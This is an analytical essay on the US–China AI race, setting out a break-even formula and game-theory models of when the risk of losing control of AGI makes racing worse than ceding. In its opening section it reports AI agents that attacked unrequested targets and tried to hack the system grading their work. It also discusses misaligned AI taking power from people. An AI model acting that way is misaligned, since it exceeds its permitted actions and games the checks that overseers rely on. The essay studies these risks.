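# The misalignment risk at which winning an AI race becomes worse than losing it

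## Why a risky win might be worse than a rival's win

A country that leads the world in artificial intelligence may believe that it can build human-level AI first, with some chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, a rival will build the same thing. When the chance of losing control is very small, most people who fear the rival would press ahead. When loss of control is almost certain, pressing ahead makes little sense even for them, because no country would get the benefits of winning. The break-even probability is the point between these extremes where racing and holding back are equally good. Few of the people who argue about the race have put a number on this probability.

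Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence means AI far beyond that level. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its builders did not intend. Small cases already exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which misaligned AI permanently takes power from people, whether or not it kills them.

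Racing means accepting extra risk to develop AGI as fast as possible, before a rival does. Ceding means giving up on being first while the rival continues. A safe win means building AGI first and keeping control of it. The possible outcomes are a safe win for one's own side, a safe win for the rival, or loss of control, which is much the same disaster whichever country's laboratory it starts in. Most people in the debate rank their own side's safe win highest. They disagree about how much worse the rival's safe win would be, and about how likely racing or ceding is to end in loss of control.

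### A rival's victory could be permanent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team responsible for controlling superintelligence, made the best-known early case for racing. In June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript in which he predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Lawfare noted at the time that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. His argument about China is in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

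The argument starts with military power. Aschenbrenner thinks a state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of weapons development into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring similar superiority, and could even let a state find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough. A lead that lets its holder impose its will on all rivals is usually called a decisive advantage.

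Aschenbrenner also thinks China could win the AI race. It can make adequate chips, it builds power stations much faster than the United States, and it could steal either the key algorithms or a finished model from poorly guarded American laboratories. On this view, if the United States held back, China would take the lead.

In Aschenbrenner's account, the main danger is how long the result would last. Dictators have always had to worry about coups and uprisings. A ruler whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would not, and could use mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection to suppress private dissent. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and he does not base his argument on American values being better. He wants to preserve the competition and experiment through which societies correct their mistakes, which permanent rule by one party would end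 everywhere. This is the strongest part of the case for accepting risk. People can outlive a bad regime that lasts fifty years, so a rival's victory would have to be permanent to be nearly as bad as losing control of AI.

He writes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all," but he is less sure about the premise than this conclusion suggests. He admits that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends, and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence.

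Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks from the AI itself during the rapid phase. He says the leader may need to pause for about six months in the middle of it, or move a large share of its computing power to safety research. A country with a two-year lead would have time to do this. If the lead were only two months, both sides would abandon caution, and the winner's victory would probably be "pyrrhic". He dismisses a treaty as fanciful, since either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage within months. He therefore advises getting far ahead and then using part of the lead to work on safety. Anthropic restated this in milder terms in May 2026, hoping that democracies could secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party.

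Aschenbrenner's advice does not cover the case that matters most here, in which the lead turns out to be two months and the engineers do not trust the system they are about to build. He says this would be terrible, but the chapter contains no probability of losing control, so a reader cannot work out whether he would go ahead or let China go first.

### A win for nobody

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has made the opposing case in several essays. Her 2023 article for Time starts with the classic arms race, in which two countries pile up weapons and neither gains on the other, but each would lose a war if it stopped. That trap depends on it being possible to get ahead and win. With AI, she argues, "the winner may be advanced AI itself," in which case rushing can be the losing move even for a selfish player.

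In her later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that people miss this because they confuse racing with having an incentive to race. Companies and governments are going as fast as they can, and they call it a race, but that doesn't show that going fast serves their interests. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which doesn't make the event a chess tournament. The distinction matters because people use the importance of winning to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and giving up on agreements with rivals they assume can't be persuaded. Both justifications hold only if the incentives are those of a race.

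She compares the AI race to several cities, each hauling a large wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are hauling in horses is not, on its own, a reason for a city to want the biggest one in its own square.

The Trojan horse image works well against the bare claim that one must race because others are racing, but Aschenbrenner's side would insist that a misaligned superintelligence in a Chinese laboratory would not stop at the Chinese border. If a neighboring city hauls in a horse full of soldiers, that city falls, but you may be safe behind your own wall. Refusing to build superintelligence does not protect you in the same way. Grace's earlier image in Time captures this shared danger better. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could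 get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that although sprinting may break the ice under them all, he can probably sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might go for it.

That thought about Bob is the most respectable reason for racing, and Grace had already included it among the objections in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), crediting it to the blogger Scott Alexander. The objection is that if safety-minded people slow AI down, they will mostly slow it in the United States. Whether the world survives will then depend on the competence of people elsewhere, and what the future is like if it does will depend on their values. These are separate worries, since a rival's competence affects how likely it is to lose control, while its values affect how bad things would be if it kept control.

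Grace's view is also conditional. In the Time article, she says that whether rushing is worthwhile depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, whether second place is a small loss or a major disaster, how much the danger grows when others speed up, and how the others respond. Some answers to these questions would support Aschenbrenner's position, but she does not give answers herself. She argues that going slowly could be the best selfish move, and that the people now racing have not shown otherwise.

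### Two numbers the argument needs

Conversations about pausing AI often go wrong in the same way. A supporter of a pause says that advanced AI could plausibly take power from humanity, so the United States should stop. An opponent answers that China would then get there first. The supporter replies that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so it hardly matters who builds it. The opponent objects that the supporter is now treating a plausible danger as a certain one, and returns to China, which the opponent sees as a real adversary with designs on Taiwan and its chip factories.

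Both sides have a point, but neither argument is complete. "China would get there first" counts against a pause only to the extent that a safe Chinese win would be bad, and the opponent has not said how bad it would be. The supporter replies that the danger is the same whoever builds the AI. If so, and if disaster is not certain, the danger gives no reason to prefer that China build it. To defend a pause that China would ignore, the supporter has to argue that racing makes loss of control more likely than ceding would. That could be true, for instance if China would take more care without a close competitor, but the supporter has not given either probability.

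Deciding whether to race requires two estimates. The first is how likely loss of control is if one's own side races, compared with how likely it is if the rival builds AGI unopposed. The second is how bad losing to the rival would be, compared with both a safe win and loss of control. Two ministers could agree that racing carries a one-in-five chance of disaster and still vote differently. A minister who regards permanent foreign dictatorship as no better than extinction will race at almost any odds, because ceding leaves nothing worth protecting. A minister who expects the rival's world to be less free but still well worth living in has a lot to lose, and would want to know whether the rival, if unopposed, would run a smaller risk than one in five. Ministers who agreed about how bad the dictatorship would be could also vote differently if their forecasts differed.

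Public statements rarely give separate risk estimates for winning the AI race and for abandoning it. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Taken literally, this means there is no chance that the winner loses control of its AI. The same article cites a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who gives AI a 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade, but that estimate covers AI in general and doesn't distinguish a race that America wins from one it abandons. Amodei says that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. The hard question is how much of one risk he would accept to avoid the other.

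### The contest in late 2026

American companies lead Chinese ones by months. The research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months and found that it had ranged from four to 14 since 2023, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Speaking for Anthropic in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra put the gap at six to nine months, and perhaps 18 if Chinese developers could not distill American models (train their own to imitate them). Rankings shift quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in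 the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The newest assessment, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), says the gap may be widening to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

None of these figures reaches the two years that Aschenbrenner called a healthy lead. They may also be shorter than the time safety work needs. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and he called on the industry to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If America alone took that time and China kept its present pace, America would lose its lead. But China might slow down too, because by Chhabra's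 account much of its pace comes from copying American models, and it would have less to copy. Amodei's plan avoids the problem of slowing down alone by calling for coordination, first among companies in democracies and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments.

That second step has barely begun. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had started, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). If the talks produce nothing, a leader that doubts the safety of its own systems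 can only race or cede the lead.

### Why no experiment can find the threshold

The race will happen only once, so nobody can compare how often it ends in disaster when America presses on and when it holds back. Researchers can test today's models for misalignment, and the results help forecasters guess at the risk. These tests don't help anyone judge how bad life would be if a rival won, because that is a question of politics and values.

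The evidence is therefore indirect. Simple algebra gives the break-even probability, but the result is only as reliable as the inputs. Game theorists have modeled how two rivals behave when each knows that a reckless winner could ruin both, and their answers depend heavily on how bad they assume a catastrophe would be. A few writers have used their own guesses to do a calculation for the United States and China. The inputs come from forecasts of loss of control, which vary widely, and from opinions about Chinese rule, which vary at least as much. Politicians, executives and survey respondents occasionally state how much risk would be too much, but they are often answering whether to build the technology at all, without considering a rival.

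## How the break-even probability is calculated

The calculation first assigns each outcome a value: 0 for losing control of AI, 1 for a safe win by one's own side, and v for a safe win by the rival. If v is 0.9, a safe win by the rival is nearly as good as one's own, and if v is 0.1, it is barely better than losing control.

Your v is 0.8 if you would be indifferent between a certain safe win for the rival and a gamble with an 80% chance of a safe win for your own side and a 20% chance of loss of control. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced this way of measuring value in the 1940s and proved that it works for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions.

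### If racing guarantees coming first

Suppose a side is certain to build AGI first if it races and second if it cedes. Let q_race be the chance of loss of control if it races and wins, and q_cede the chance if it cedes and the rival builds AGI first.

Racing ends in a safe win, worth 1, with probability 1 − q_race, and otherwise in loss of control, worth 0, so on average it is worth 1 − q_race. Ceding ends in the rival's safe win, worth v, with probability 1 − q_cede, so on average it is worth v(1 − q_cede). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as this kind of average, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability.

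The two choices are equally good when q_race equals

q* = 1 − v(1 − q_cede)

This is the break-even probability, above which ceding is better than racing. Equivalently, ceding is better when the chance of keeping control under racing, divided by the chance under ceding, is less than v.

A government might set v at 0.8 and think an unopposed rival would run a 15% risk of losing control. The rival then has an 85% chance of a safe win, so ceding is worth 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. Racing is worth the same when it leaves a 68% chance of keeping control, which makes the break-even probability 32%. The government should race if its engineers put the risk of racing at 25% and cede if they put it at 40%. At break-even, it accepts more than twice the risk it expects the rival to run, even though it considers a safe win by the rival four-fifths as good as its own.

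Other inputs give very different answers:

| Value of the rival's safe win (v) | Break-even probability if q_cede is 5% | Break-even probability if q_cede is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.2 | none (racing always pays) | none (racing always pays) |

Two different sets of beliefs give a break-even probability of 24%. One person thinks the rival's victory would be almost as good as their own but that the rival is careless. Another thinks the rival is careful but that its victory would be noticeably worse than their own. A poll asking what risk they accept would not distinguish them, since both would answer 24%. But if new evidence showed that the rival was more careful, or less careful, than either had supposed, their break-even probabilities would differ.

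### What different values of v imply

At v = 1, a person does not care who wins and the break-even probability is q_cede, so they should race only if their own side is the safer builder. If v is even slightly below 1, equal risks favor racing unless disaster is certain, because the risk is the same whoever builds the AI and cancels out of the comparison.

At v = 0, the rival's victory is as bad as loss of control, so racing is worthwhile at any risk below certainty. A game in Grace's 2022 essay makes the same assumption, although she wrote it to cast doubt on the arms-race picture. Each player owns ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build AI. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything. If the world survives, a player who built alone takes the other's ten units. A player who holds back while the other builds therefore loses ten units, whether through conquest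 or disaster. A player who builds too loses six on average, one for building and five from the 50% chance of disaster. Grace concludes that each player should copy the other, which makes mutual restraint possible. But with her payoffs, a player whose rival is sure to build should also build at any risk below 90%, and that threshold would be 100% if building were free. She says the numbers are made up, and the 90% figure depends heavily on the assumption that defeat is as bad as extinction.

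When v is below 0, the rival's rule is worse than loss of control. The formula then gives a break-even probability above 100%, such as 119% for v = −0.2 and q_cede = 5%, so there is no threshold. Racing is the better choice even if it is certain to end in loss of control, because ceding would probably leave the rival in charge. Someone with a v of −0.2 would be indifferent between certain loss of control and a gamble with a one in six chance of their own side's safe win and a five in six chance of the rival's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the game models of AI races discussed here, gives the rival's success a value of 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so enmity equals 1 − v. The paper allows for negative values of v but only analyzes enmity up to 1, where v = 0.

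The American Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a negative v. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. It could, but a far less extreme view is enough to justify that much risk. An official who thought the rival's victory would be only slightly worse than their own side's might set v at 0.94. If they expected the rival to run a 5% risk, they would accept a risk of almost 11%.

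### How much risk racing may add

The table might suggest that people who are pessimistic about AI should be more willing to race, since the break-even probability rises with q_cede whenever v is positive. This is misleading, because racing has to be compared with the risk that would exist anyway. Subtracting q_cede from the break-even probability gives the most extra risk that racing can add before it becomes the worse choice:

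tolerable extra risk = (1 − v)(1 − q_cede)

This amount shrinks as the background risk grows. With v at 0.8 and q_cede at 15%, racing can add up to 17 percentage points of risk, from 15% to 32%, before it becomes worse than ceding. With the same v and q_cede at 90%, it can add only two points, from 90% to 92%.

Racing breaks even when it lowers the chance of keeping control by a fixed share of what that chance would otherwise be. With v at 0.8, the share is one-fifth, which is 17 percentage points if the chance is 85% and two points if it is 10%. When disaster is likely anyway, a small absolute increase in risk removes a large part of the remaining chance of avoiding it.

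Grace reports that friends have argued to her that even if racing will very probably kill everyone, the few worlds in which humanity survives are so valuable that it matters enormously who controls them. They are right that a high chance of doom does not by itself count against racing, but ceding would also preserve those few worlds, at v times their value. If a pessimist sets v at 0.8 and expects humanity to survive in a tenth of possible futures without the race, she should race only if she is confident that racing will not reduce that tenth to less than 8%. Very few people could claim to know the risks that precisely, and the risk added by racing is harder to forecast than the total risk.

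### If one might race and still lose

A country can race and come second. Let w be its chance of winning if it races, and let q_lose be the chance of loss of control if it races and the rival wins anyway. That risk may differ from q_cede, because a rival with a competitor close behind may take less care than one with the field to itself. Racing is now worth 1 − q_race with probability w, and v(1 − q_lose) with probability 1 − w. Setting the average equal to the value of ceding gives

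q* = 1 − v[(1 − q_cede) − (1 − w)(1 − q_lose)]/w

Here q* is still the risk one can accept if one's own side wins. When w is 100%, the terms for losing are zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

If v stays at 0.8 and q_cede at 15%, but a race would raise the rival's risk to 25%, the rival's victory is worth 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 without a race and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 with one. Racing therefore makes the rival's victory worth 0.08 less, and the country can recover this loss only by winning. At even odds it wins half the time, so its own victory must be worth 0.16 more than the rival's victory in a race, or 0.76. The country's own misalignment risk can therefore be at most 24%, down from 32% when winning was certain.

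The break-even probability drops faster as the country's chance of winning falls. With a one-in-four chance, the country can accept only an 8% risk of misalignment from its own AI. With a one-in-five chance, the break-even probability is zero. If its chance of winning is lower still, the country should cede even if its own AI would be perfectly safe, because its racing mainly makes the probable winner more dangerous.

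A lower chance of winning reduces the threshold whenever v is positive and racing makes the rival less careful. If racing has no effect on the rival's care, q_lose equals q_cede and w drops out, because a country that races and loses is no worse off than if it had ceded. If a runner-up's safety research leaked to the winner and made it safer than it would have been alone, a lower chance of winning would raise the threshold. Weak contenders therefore have the most reason to consider how the leader will respond to them.

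In one case in Grace's essay, her spreadsheet model favors going as slowly as possible, even though the conditions seem clearly to favor racing. Badly built AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent is already racing at full speed, and the opponent is a little more likely to waste a good outcome. Racing at full speed oneself gives an even chance of winning. Putting all effort into safety gives no chance of winning, but half of the safety benefit reaches the opponent. The formula shows roughly why ceding is better, leaving aside the mediocre outcomes that she also includes. Racing carries a 7% risk whoever wins, ceding cuts the opponent's risk to about 3.5%, and v is about 0.95. The break-even probability is then 5%, so a 7% risk is too high to justify racing. This result depends on the ceding side using its effort to make the winner safer. If it spent nothing on safety, the opponent's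 risk would stay at 7% and racing would be the better choice.

### Why the zero point does not matter

Putting loss of control at 0 may look like a claim that extinction is merely neutral. It is only a convention, like the zero on a thermometer. Adding the same amount to every outcome's value, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every choice between gambles unchanged, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as uniqueness "up to positive affine transformation." What matters is how far the rival's victory lies along the line from loss of control to one's own victory. On any scale,

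v = (value of the rival's safe win − value of loss of control) / (value of one's own safe win − value of loss of control)

This makes it possible to compare papers that use different scales. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a safe win a value of 1, a safe loss a value of 1 − W and a catastrophe a value of −C, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C has no upper limit. Adding C to all three values and dividing by 1 + C turns them into 1, v and 0, with v = 1 − W/(1 + C). The formula needs no separate term for how bad a catastrophe is, because v already accounts for it.

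Under this conversion, the threshold also falls as the catastrophe gets worse. Suppose the winner takes everything, so that W is 1. If C is 0, v is 0 and any risk below certainty is worth running. If C is 4, v is 0.8. If C is 99, v is 0.99, and a government facing a 15% risk from the rival could accept less than 16% from itself. People who believe that extinction is incomparably worse than any political defeat should therefore set v close to 1 and want the safer builder to win, whoever it is. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to argue that the rival's victory would also destroy most of what makes the future valuable, as Aschenbrenner does when he describes a dictatorship that never ends.

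Two different thresholds are both written q*, which adds to the confusion. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses q* for the chance of doom below which building AI alone is better than nobody building it. The essay assigns a value of zero to a world where nobody builds AI, so if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is better only when the chance of doom is below 10%. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect this figure, because no rival is building AI in either case.

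The essay also assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so its values for winning, losing and doom are 1, −1 and −9. On the scale used here, v is 0.8 and a world without AGI is worth 0.9. Someone with these values should refuse to build at any risk above 10% if the rival would also hold back, but should race at risks up to 32% if the rival would build regardless and run a 15% risk. A person who calls a 20% risk unacceptable and then votes to race is therefore not necessarily contradicting themselves, because they may believe that the rival will not stop.

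### What the formula assumes

Comparing averages assumes a risk-neutral chooser, who treats a gamble as exactly as good as its average outcome. If a government set v by imagining gambles, as described above, then v already reflects its dislike of risk. Few people would set v that way. They are more likely to judge that life under the rival would be about 80% as good, and then to feel that an average understates how much disaster matters. Philosophers have developed alternatives to expected utility for people who feel this way. One simple version squares the chance of a good ending before multiplying it by the value of that ending, which penalizes risky choices. In the worked case with v at 0.8 and q_cede at 15%, squaring lowers the break-even probability from 32% to 24%. A cautious government that bases v on quality of life should therefore treat the formula's answer as too high.

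The formula also assumes a single choice. One common argument for choosing the option with the best average outcome is that doing so works best over many repetitions, but a race for AGI offers no repetitions. That leaves the argument from consistent preferences, which some people find less persuasive when everything is at stake. Governments can also change course. Roussel and colleagues model a one-shot game, but they expect that with a sequence of decisions it would be rational to pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the opponent. Conversely, a government might start racing at a risk above the threshold and plan to stop if its tests went badly. That is reasonable only if the tests would reveal the danger in time and the government could stop. Even then, the race may already have made the rival less careful.

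The calculation also depends on there being only two players. If a third country or a company could also build AGI, ceding to one rival would not determine who wins, and v and q_cede would each become averages over the possible winners. In most of the cases that Armstrong and colleagues study, adding teams makes disaster more likely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which firms race once the number of competitors exceeds a critical level, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The two-player formula also assumes that the first AGI determines the outcome. If a defeated rival could still build its own after a safe win, q_race would have to include the chance that the rival's later system escapes control.

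A race may also have no winner. Mateusz, writing for the research organization Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose its will. A race between near-equals could end in a long armed standoff, or in a first strike by the side that expected to lose. The calculation needs a probability and a place on the scale for each such outcome. If racing carried a 10% chance of a war as bad as loss of control, and ceding carried none, the break-even probability in the worked case would fall from 32% to about 24%. Mateusz also warns against judging a race by whether the winner ends up ahead of the loser, because both can end up worse off than before. The formula avoids this mistake by comparing racing with ceding rather than one country with the other.

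The most demanding assumption is that conquest and extinction can be measured on one scale. Someone who would not accept any added chance of extinction to escape foreign rule has no v below 1, and for that person the only question is who would build more safely. People who accept a common scale can still disagree about whose interests it should measure. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that most people who controlled a superintelligence would produce a good future in the long run, but that their political enemies would probably fare worst in the short term. A leader who expects to be among those enemies has a personal reason to set v lower than the public would. With q_cede at 15%, a leader whose v is 0.3 would race at any risk up to 74.5%, while citizens whose v is 0.8 would want to stop at 32%.

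## Game models in which shared catastrophe does not deter racing

The break-even formula treats the rival's behavior as fixed. In a real race, the rival is making the same calculation, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Economists study such contests as preemption games, in which either player can move at any time and moving first is an advantage. David Tan applied this approach to AGI in a model published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. He concludes that two rational states will deploy an AGI even though both expect it to leave them worse off, and that a worse catastrophe will not deter them.

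### How the catastrophe drops out

In Tan's model, the first of the two states to deploy AGI becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. V is the economic value of AGI, I is what the leader spends to build it, and S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The AGI is aligned with probability π, so the risk of losing control is 1 − π. If that happens, each state suffers damage D. The expected payoffs are

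leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a misaligned AGI ruins both states whichever of them built it. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives the advantage of going first:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

D drops out because a state choosing between leading and following runs the same risk of catastrophe either way, so it can ignore how bad the catastrophe would be. The same cancellation appeared in the break-even formula, where equal risks favor racing whenever v is below 1. In Tan's symbols, leaving out the cost I, v is (SV + D)/((1 − S)V + D). A larger D pushes v toward 1, but v stays below 1 as long as the leader gets more than half the prize.

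The probability of catastrophe does not vanish in the same way, because the leader collects its prize only if the AGI is aligned. The advantage of going first therefore shrinks as π falls. If V is 10, I is 1 and the follower gets nothing, going first is no longer worthwhile once the risk exceeds 90%. Grace's game with ten units of wealth has the same threshold for the same reason, and a threshold that high hardly deters racing.

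### The suicide region

Tan derives two values of AGI at which behavior should change. Above the preemption threshold, a state would rather lead than follow:

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Above the survival threshold, deploying is worth more than nothing even after counting the expected damage:

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the gap between them the "suicide region." A state in this region expects to lose by deploying AGI, but to lose more if its rival deploys instead.

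Suppose AGI is worth 3, costs 1 to build and has an 80% chance of being aligned, and the follower gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 1.25, whatever the value of D.

| Damage from catastrophe (D) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of going first | Survival threshold (V_S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | −0.6 | −2 | 1.4 | 3.75 |
| 100 | −18.6 | −20 | 1.4 | 26.25 |

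When D is 10, the suicide region runs from 1.25 to 3.75, so an AGI worth 3 falls inside it. When D is 100, the region extends to 26.25. It widens because D raises the survival threshold but leaves the preemption threshold unchanged. As D grows, both states should therefore regret more of the deployments that would have happened anyway, but neither deploys sooner.

If neither state deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −0.6, but they still might not wait. Tan assumes that safety improves with the time τ spent on research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, the chance of alignment is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 86% after four. With V still at 3 and D at 10, if one state planned to deploy after two years, its rival would expect to lose 3.7 by letting it do so and only 2.8 by deploying the day before. The first state can make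 the same calculation, so it would plan to deploy a day before its rival.

The dates keep getting earlier until going first is no better than following. This happens after about ten months, when the AGI has only a one-in-three chance of being aligned and each state expects to lose 6.7. A builder with no rival would have waited at least three years and nine months, until the chance of alignment was about 85%.

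*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar result without fixing the risk in advance. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each firm spends more on speed when there are more competitors. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, explained why firms would pursue an AGI with a negative expected value. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could explain why some executives call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about, since rules that bound everyone would let them slow down without falling behind.

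### Why nuclear deterrence does not carry over

Mutual fear of destruction is supposed to have kept the Cold War cold, and Tan argues that it can't do the same for AGI. In his nuclear comparison, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can fire back. A state that holds back keeps the status quo, which is worth 0. Striking first therefore pays only if the prize is greater than

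[I + (1 − π)D] / π

This formula still includes D, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the numbers above, the prize would have to exceed 3.75 when D is 10 and 26.25 when D is 100 for a first strike to be worthwhile. These are also the survival thresholds in the table. Fear of retaliation makes a nuclear power as cautious as an AGI builder with no competitor.

Tan presents the argument to a policy audience in an article for the Lowy Institute. He writes that the winner alone would enjoy supremacy while everyone shares the risk of extinction, so the rational move is to ignore the risk. States will race, he adds, because they see guaranteed defeat as the worse outcome. His model does not require defeat to be worse than extinction, though this remark could be read that way. In the example above, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −10 or −100.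 The states race because giving up would not make them safer. The argument therefore applies even to a government that would find life under its rival tolerable.

In the comparison, however, the nuclear rival holds its fire when the first state does, while the AGI rival goes ahead anyway. Tan argues that a state that strikes first with nuclear weapons risks retaliation, while the first state to deploy AGI faces no comparable threat. Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes and disagrees with, makes the related argument that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. Both arguments give a state good reason to fear a rival determined to build, but neither shows that the rival is determined.

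### The saviour premium

So far both states have run the same risk. Tan also considers a state that believes it is the safer builder. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of going first becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium." It brings D back into the calculation, now as a reason to race. A state might give its own AGI a 90% chance of being aligned and its rival's an 80% chance. If D is 10, the premium is 1, which covers the cost of building, so the state would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to stop its rival from deploying one. If D is 100, the premium is 10. Those who most fear the catastrophe therefore have the most reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than the rival. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of AI companies.

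If the belief is true, the reasoning is sound, because everyone is better off when the more careful side builds. But both sides can hold the belief at once, and at most one can be right. Tan relates this to the "unilateralist's curse," Nick Bostrom and colleagues' term for situations in which any one of several actors can take a risky step alone. The most optimistic actor is likely to take it, even if the others have judged the risk better.

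Laboratories can also easily misestimate π_self. It should reflect the safety of an AGI built in a hurry, with a competitor close behind, but a laboratory that is proud of its safety team may base its estimate on how it works when it has time.

### Changing the payoffs

Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they leave these payoffs unchanged. One of his two proposals for changing them is for a regulator to require the leader to post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification. Only the leader would bear this loss, so it would not cancel out. The penalty would have to be 2D, twice the damage each state would suffer, to delay deployment until it benefits the two states together. Tan accepts that nobody could post this much against global ruin, but he thinks a smaller sum would help and the full amount might be feasible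 for survivable disasters.

The alternative is a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the winnings. With V at 3, D at 10 and the other numbers as in the table, competition triggers deployment as soon as AGI is worth 1.25, but the two states together gain only if it is worth more than 6.25. Giving the follower 40% of the prize would raise the preemption threshold to 6.25, and an equal split would remove any reason to go first. But the loser could not enforce the treaty against a winner with a decisive advantage, and a government that trusted its rival to honor it anyway would probably not have been so afraid of losing.

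Tan also expects little from a "warning shot," a limited AI disaster that alarms governments without ending civilization. Such an accident would raise their estimate of D, which cancels out, or speed up the race if each side thinks it is the safer one. This argument seems incomplete, because governments would also learn something about the danger of rushing from an accident in a rushed project, and that would change π_self as well as D.

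### When the catastrophe matters again

The saviour premium turns negative if haste makes the racing side less safe than a rival with time to spare. Let V be 1 and D be 9, let building be free and the follower get nothing, and suppose that an unhurried rival would have an 85% chance of building an aligned AGI. The advantage of going first is then

π_self + 9(π_self − 0.85) = 10π_self − 7.65

Racing pays only if π_self is above 76.5%, which means that it stops paying when the racer's own risk passes 23.5%.

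The general formula gives the same figure. Tan values a catastrophe at −9, the rival's safe win at 0 and one's own safe win at 1. The rival's safe win is therefore nine-tenths of the way from catastrophe to one's own safe win, so v is 0.9 and the break-even probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%. Tan's basic model has no such threshold because he gives both builders the same π.

D also becomes a deterrent if haste makes a builder less safe, because a larger D pushes v toward 1 and so lowers the break-even probability. Severity is irrelevant only when the two risks are exactly equal. If they differ at all, a large D magnifies the difference, which can favor either racing or ceding. The result then depends mainly on whether racing does make a builder less safe, which the model cannot show.

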